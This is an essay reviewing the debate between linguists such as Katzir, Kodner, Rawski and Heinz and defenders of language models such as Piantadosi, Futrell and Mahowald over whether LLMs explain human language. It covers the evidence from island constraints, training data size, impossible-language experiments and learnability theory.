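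Researchers also need linguistic concepts to describe what they find. Futrell and Mahowald borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, about aliens who predict human behaviour from atomic physics alone. The aliens can tell that a clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop, but they miss that the person wants coffee. A full account of a network's circuits would be similarly incomplete if it never mentioned grammatical subjects. If interpretability research produces an explanation, it will be in what researchers write about the network, probably in terms that linguists would recognize. Piantadosi, by contrast, claims that the trained model is already the theory.

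### In principle, or only for now?

Not all the critics say that an LLM could never be a theory of language. Chomsky comes closest to saying so. In a 2022 discussion that Milway quotes, Chomsky said that engineers can improve a system that is too weak but usually can't fix one that is too strong, and that he saw no conceivable remedy for LLMs. Future research could answer Milway's own question about how the models work, though he also holds that we can learn nothing from them about the human capacity for language.

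Kodner and colleagues make two different objections to treating neural networks as theories. They write that the networks "cannot constitute scientific theories" because they "currently explain very little about language", which could change. They also argue that looking for a theory inside an approximator is a category error, an objection that better networks would not answer. Rawski and Baumont's reported words are compatible with either objection. "Kludge" sounds final, but an explanation extracted from a model might meet their standard of explanatory power.

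Fulton says that a language model should not be the theory, because it is a tool that does not explain. But he adds that theories are tools too, and that linguists already rely on devices such as tree diagrams and tables of constraints. He thinks relating those devices to reality is not so different from relating a language model to reality, except that linguists designed the devices to find things out. Some researchers build language models for that purpose too, and Fulton sees no reason not to use them. With proper grounding, he suggests, such a model might be hard to distinguish from an average theory.

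Theories have also begun with the study of a tool. Futrell and Mahowald recall that the French engineer Sadi Carnot was trying to understand steam engines in 1824 when he introduced an ad hoc concept that later developed into entropy, now a basic idea in physics. But the steam engine was not itself a theory of entropy, so Carnot and his successors had to develop one. Fulton similarly asks anyone who wants to refute a linguistic theory with a language model to provide a separate theory that connects the model to the facts and explains those facts causally.

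## How do the other critics' arguments differ from Rawski's?

The arguments that Piantadosi and Fulton report from Rawski and Baumont would hold even if a model learned perfect English from no more language than a child hears. That success would not prove that the model works as people do, and the model might still explain nothing. Most of the other critics also make claims that experiments can test, about what models fail to learn, how much text they need, or what else they could learn just as easily. Researchers have run many such experiments since 2023.

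### Katzir's two sentences

Katzir, whose first version is dated 17 March 2023, sets what he calls a low bar. If LLMs are anything like people, they should draw the same distinctions as people after training on the same amount of language. He asked ChatGPT which of two sentences was better English. Slightly simplified, they were:

1. The person that Mary met and that John will ask Ed about has arrived.
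2. The person that Mary met and that John will ask Ed about his idea has arrived.

The first sentence has a gap in both joined clauses, after "met" and after "about", where "the person" would otherwise go. The second has a gap in only one clause, and English speakers reject it. The linguist John Ross described this pattern in 1967. ChatGPT preferred the second sentence, calling it clearer and more informative. Katzir adds that he and two colleagues tested four other models on the pattern in 2022, and all four failed.

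Piantadosi describes failures like the one in Katzir's example as anecdotes. He wants critics to say which sentences matter and to show how well an implemented Minimalist grammar handles them. That comparison would be necessary for choosing between two theories, but even without it, Katzir's example shows that ChatGPT's knowledge of English differed from a speaker's.

Some of Katzir's other tests soon became outdated. GPT-3.5 could not work out who did what in "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang", and did no better when Katzir told it to think longer. People also stumble over such sentences, but often succeed with more time. Katzir takes this as evidence that people have knowledge they cannot always use in the moment, and he argues that an LLM's mistakes show it lacks that knowledge. But he also reported that GPT-4 already seemed to handle these sentences, and developers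 now build models that reason at length before answering, so extra time can now help them.

He also showed ChatGPT strings such as "aabbbccddd", which have as many a's as c's and as many b's as d's. ChatGPT missed the pattern and added e's. Katzir blames backpropagation. When he and his colleagues trained networks to find the shortest combined description of the rule and the data, the networks solved such patterns perfectly. His criticism is therefore about current LLMs, and he sees no reason why more humanlike AI could not exist.

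Katzir also anticipated that later models would pass his tests. He wrote that it would change nothing if a bigger GPT learned Ross's pattern from even more text, because the question is what a learner concludes from the amount of language a child hears. The fluency of today's leading models is therefore not evidence against his argument.

The evidence on gaps is still mixed. In *LLMs are not children*, a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Lidz and Howitt (2026) accept that models learn some island constraints on questions, though less robustly than people do. Speakers reject both "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?" and "It is syntax that engineers ignore the claim that humans need", although the two constructions look quite different. Lidz and Howitt report that models can treat evidence for the constraint in one construction as evidence against it in another.

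Katzir's second argument concerns patterns across languages. No known language has a word like his invented "gleeb", where "Gleeb boys smoke" means that there are more boys than smokers. You can check "Every boy smokes" by looking only at boys, but for "gleeb" you would also have to count smokers who are not boys. No known language has a sound pattern that works like a palindrome, either. Katzir says that nothing in an LLM would lead to these absences.

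Piantadosi replies that causes outside grammar may explain the patterns Katzir describes. Limits on memory could rule out palindromes, which children can learn in experiments and even monkeys can learn with difficulty. Other researchers have derived the restriction on words like "every" from more general principles. These are good reasons to doubt that the patterns come from an inborn grammar, but they do not refute Katzir's argument that an LLM lacks the biases that produce them, whatever the source of those biases.

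### Thirty thousand years of listening

Kodner and colleagues report that GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A child who hears ten million a year, their upper estimate, would need 30,000 years to hear that many. BERT, a leading model a year or so earlier, trained on 3.3 billion. They think this growth in training data is unlikely to reverse, since engineers get better results by adding data and have no commercial reason to stop.

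Piantadosi answers that nobody has shown that models need so much text to learn syntax. Companies add data to improve reasoning and conversation, and models may use most of it to learn what words mean. Children learn meanings partly by seeing and handling things, so a model that has only text could need far more of it without being worse at grammar. He expected the BabyLM Challenge to help settle the question.

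BabyLM is a competition to train models on at most 100 million words, or about ten years of input at Kodner and colleagues' rate. After the first round, in 2023, the organizers reported that the winning design had outperformed models trained on trillions of words. This supports Piantadosi's guess that much of the grammar in the tests does not require enormous amounts of text. But the tests included BLiMP, so the earlier doubts about shortcuts apply too. In the second round, in 2024, the organizers found that scores rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training. More computation evidently lets a model learn more from a small amount of text, but it is not obvious that children learn this way.

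Even with equal data, language models would not learn the way children do. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman (2026), in another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, point out that children's early words are mostly names for concrete things, while a model's early output is full of "the", commas and full stops. Children also add structure they never heard or saw. Deaf children at a school in Nicaragua, for example, turned a rudimentary system of signs into a full language over a few cohorts. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman are unsure whether a language model could do anything similar, since its training rewards it for reproducing the patterns in its data.

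### Impossible languages

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages equally easily. Andrea Moro, Matteo Greco and Stefano Cappa made the same argument in 2023. If they are right, a model's success in learning English tells us little about why people learn languages like English and not others. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) explains that testing models on impossible languages differs from an ordinary benchmark because it checks whether models share people's inability to learn certain things.

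Piantadosi objected that nobody had measured how much data a model needs for each kind of language. He also found it ironic that generative linguists, after decades of saying that learning could not work, now complained that it worked too well. The linguists' two complaints are compatible, though, because a learner could need far too much English data and still learn a scrambled language just as fast.

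In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions had shuffled or reversed words, and others had a counting rule, such as placing the marker for a singular or plural verb four words after the verb. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. The models trained on possible languages reached lower perplexities in fewer training steps. In a second experiment, the models learned the ordinary placement of the verb marker better than the placements that required counting.

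A small experiment from February 2026 points the same way. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) began from the hypothesis that GPT-2 would learn both kinds of language equally well. The measure was loss, the error that training tries to reduce:

| Training language | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Natural language | 0.83 |
| Negation depends on whether a count is odd or even | 1.63 |
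| Reversed | 1.81 |

These gaps are large, but each figure comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary between runs.

Critics dispute what Kallini and colleagues found. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, write that only two of the impossible languages were clearly harder and that the models learned several others almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald, two of Kallini's co-authors, reply that every impossible version was harder than English. Both descriptions could be accurate, because some of the differences could be small. The results do contradict the claim that models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily, but a small difference in difficulty is much weaker than a human inability to learn impossible languages.

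The linguist Tim Hunter raised a different problem in 2025. He argues that Kallini and colleagues did not compare rules that refer to phrases with rules that count words, which is the crucial contrast on the generative view. A marker four words away from its verb could be hard to learn because of the distance, whether or not the rule involves counting.

Results from other languages are less favourable to the models. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that GPT-2 could largely tell real languages from their own impossible versions, but that its learning did not separate real languages as a group from impossible ones, so an impossible version of one language could be easier for it than another real language. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) applied Kallini and colleagues' method across languages and found that the models often preferred the impossible version of a language to the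 real one.

So the claim that LLMs learn possible and impossible languages equally easily is false for at least some pairs of languages, but nobody has shown that the languages a model learns more easily are the ones humans can learn. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis and colleagues (2025) nevertheless repeat the claim that LLMs learn impossible languages just as well, and conclude that LLMs are uninformative about how children learn. They add that children cannot acquire rules based on linear order.

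The human side of the comparison is also uncertain. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Moro, one of the experimenters, interprets the results differently because activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in language, rose as people mastered the real rules but not the invented ones. This suggests that they learned the invented rules in some other way. The learners were also adults, who can treat a strange rule as a puzzle, so we can't infer from the experiment what a child would do.

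In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025), Kallini and Christopher Potts propose responding to the failures by changing a model's design until it separates possible from impossible languages better, then asking whether people share the feature that made the difference. For example, many current models can in effect recall long stretches of text perfectly, so researchers could limit that memory and see whether the impossible languages become harder to learn. Researchers would then be able to use the models to form hypotheses about people, even if today's versions fail the test.

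These results count for or against Rawski and Baumont only if the two argued that networks can learn to approximate anything. In *You can't be neutral on a moving train*, Heinz and Rawski (2026) deny that the page says this and call Futrell and Mahowald's reading a straw man.

### No learner without bias

Kodner and colleagues also argue from the mathematical theory of learning, and this argument does not depend on how good models are in a given year. In this theory, a learning problem is defined by a set of possible languages and the kinds of data the learner may receive. An algorithm solves the problem only if it arrives at the right language, or close to it, for every language in the set and every permitted kind of data.

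Whether a learner can always find the right language depends on the set of possible languages. Suppose sentences consist only of the letter a. One possible language allows any number of a's, and each of the others has a maximum. A learner hears "a", "aa" and "aaa". If it guesses that there is no maximum when the maximum is three, nothing it hears later will correct it, because it hears only sentences in the language. But if it always guesses the smallest language that fits, it will never arrive at the unlimited one. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no strategy succeeds on every language in such a set. If the learner could exclude the unlimited language from the start, guessing the smallest language that fits would work.

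Piantadosi cited a 2007 result by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi, whose ideal learner can learn any computable language. Kodner and colleagues point out that this learner works only on data from a restricted kind of source and performs calculations that no computer could carry out. They conclude that learning with realistic amounts of data and time requires a restricted set of hypotheses.

Piantadosi replies that a large set of hypotheses does not always require a lot of data, since each bit of information can eliminate half of them. Twenty bits would reduce a million hypotheses to one. He and Yuan Yang reported in 2022 that a program could learn key grammatical patterns from very little data while searching a huge space of algorithms. This is a good reply, but halving an infinite set leaves an infinite set, so the learner must also favour some hypotheses over others, perhaps the simpler ones.

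Rawski and Heinz had made this point against Joe Pater in 2019, in "No free lunch in linguistics or machine learning". The title refers to theorems about a learner's average performance over every possible world. Suppose a learner has seen some examples and must answer yes or no about a new one. Among all the worlds that fit the examples, the answer is yes in half and no in half, so every learner is right half the time on average. A learner that does better in the actual world must have a bias that suits that world. So a neural network that learns language well has a bias that suits language. Kodner and colleagues use the same argument against Piantadosi's description of LLMs as relatively unconstrained.

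The argument that every learner has a bias leaves open what the bias is. Engineers might add biases to a network, and Kodner and colleagues ask what these would be "if not some form of the Universal Grammar". Piantadosi answers that Universal Grammar is a more specific proposal, and that the question is whether the biases are innate, particular to language and of the kind Chomsky described. He is right, because the argument also applies to a chess program and so cannot establish that children have an inborn grammar.

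The dispute continued in 2026 over what kind of bias neural networks have. Futrell and Mahowald distinguish hard constraints, which exclude a hypothesis, from soft ones, which only make it less likely. They say the success of LLMs is evidence against the view that the biases needed for language must be hard and narrowly linguistic. Heinz and Rawski reply that the supposedly soft biases rest on hidden hard ones, such as a fixed set of computable hypotheses. They also say that supposedly general biases are "domain-specific" biases of a different sort, because they depend on the network's design and task.

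Futrell and Mahowald object that these definitions make the terms trivial. No learner can consider uncomputable hypotheses, so every learner would have hard constraints under these definitions. Cognitive scientists normally call a learner "domain-general" if its biases do not limit it to a single subject such as language. That usage is more helpful here, because the two sides disagree about whether children have biases that serve only language. Heinz and Rawski's point still matters as a warning, since calling a bias soft or general does not explain why it suits language.

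### Rawski's experiments and proofs

If every network has biases, researchers can try to identify them, and Rawski has helped to do so. For *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages* (2022), Valvoda, Saphra, Rawski and colleagues randomly generated 2,800 finite-state transducers. Each time one of these machines reads a letter, it writes something and moves to another internal state, a step called a transition. The researchers typically collected 20,000 pairs of input and output strings from each machine, trained an LSTM on most of them and tested it on the rest.

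The network usually learned a machine completely or failed almost completely. Success depended on how often the training examples used each transition, and learning became reliable at about 400 examples per transition, though a larger network needed fewer.

The well-known SCAN dataset, in which a network must turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions, did not fit the pattern. A transducer for the task needs 7,728 states. By the team's rule, that is far too many to learn from 20,000 examples, yet the network learned the task almost perfectly. A small grammar of a more powerful kind can generate the same data, so Valvoda and colleagues suggest that the size of a transducer is the wrong measure of what is difficult for this network. The failed prediction had helped them discover something about the network's bias. However, the experiment used artificial languages and a small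 LSTM, and does not show how an LLM learns English.

Rawski has also worked on what transformers can compute in principle. *Transformers as Transducers* (2024), which he wrote with Strobl, Angluin and others, studies simplified transformers that turn one string into another. In the simplest type, each position in the string can attend to only one other position at a time. Such a transformer can move the last letter of a string to the front, turning "abc" into "cab". Each position copies the letter on its left. The first position has no letter on its left, so it copies the letter that has nothing on its right.

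The team proved exactly which transformations this type can perform. It cannot reverse strings of arbitrary length, a task that looks only slightly harder, but a transformer that can spread its attention equally over several positions can. These results concern what a network could compute with some choice of parameters, and a network might still fail to learn a transformation that it is able to perform.

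This work shows that Rawski considers neural networks worth studying, both in experiments and in proofs. It does not show that he regards them as models of the human mind, since the proofs don't depend on that view. He states his opinion of LLMs more directly in the 2026 commentary, where he and Heinz call them an engineering achievement but also "a scientific embarrassment to language scientists". They say LLMs will remain an embarrassment until they reveal new phenomena or explain the human capacity for language. They also criticize Futrell and Mahowald for leaving out thirty years of work that used neural networks within generative linguistics.
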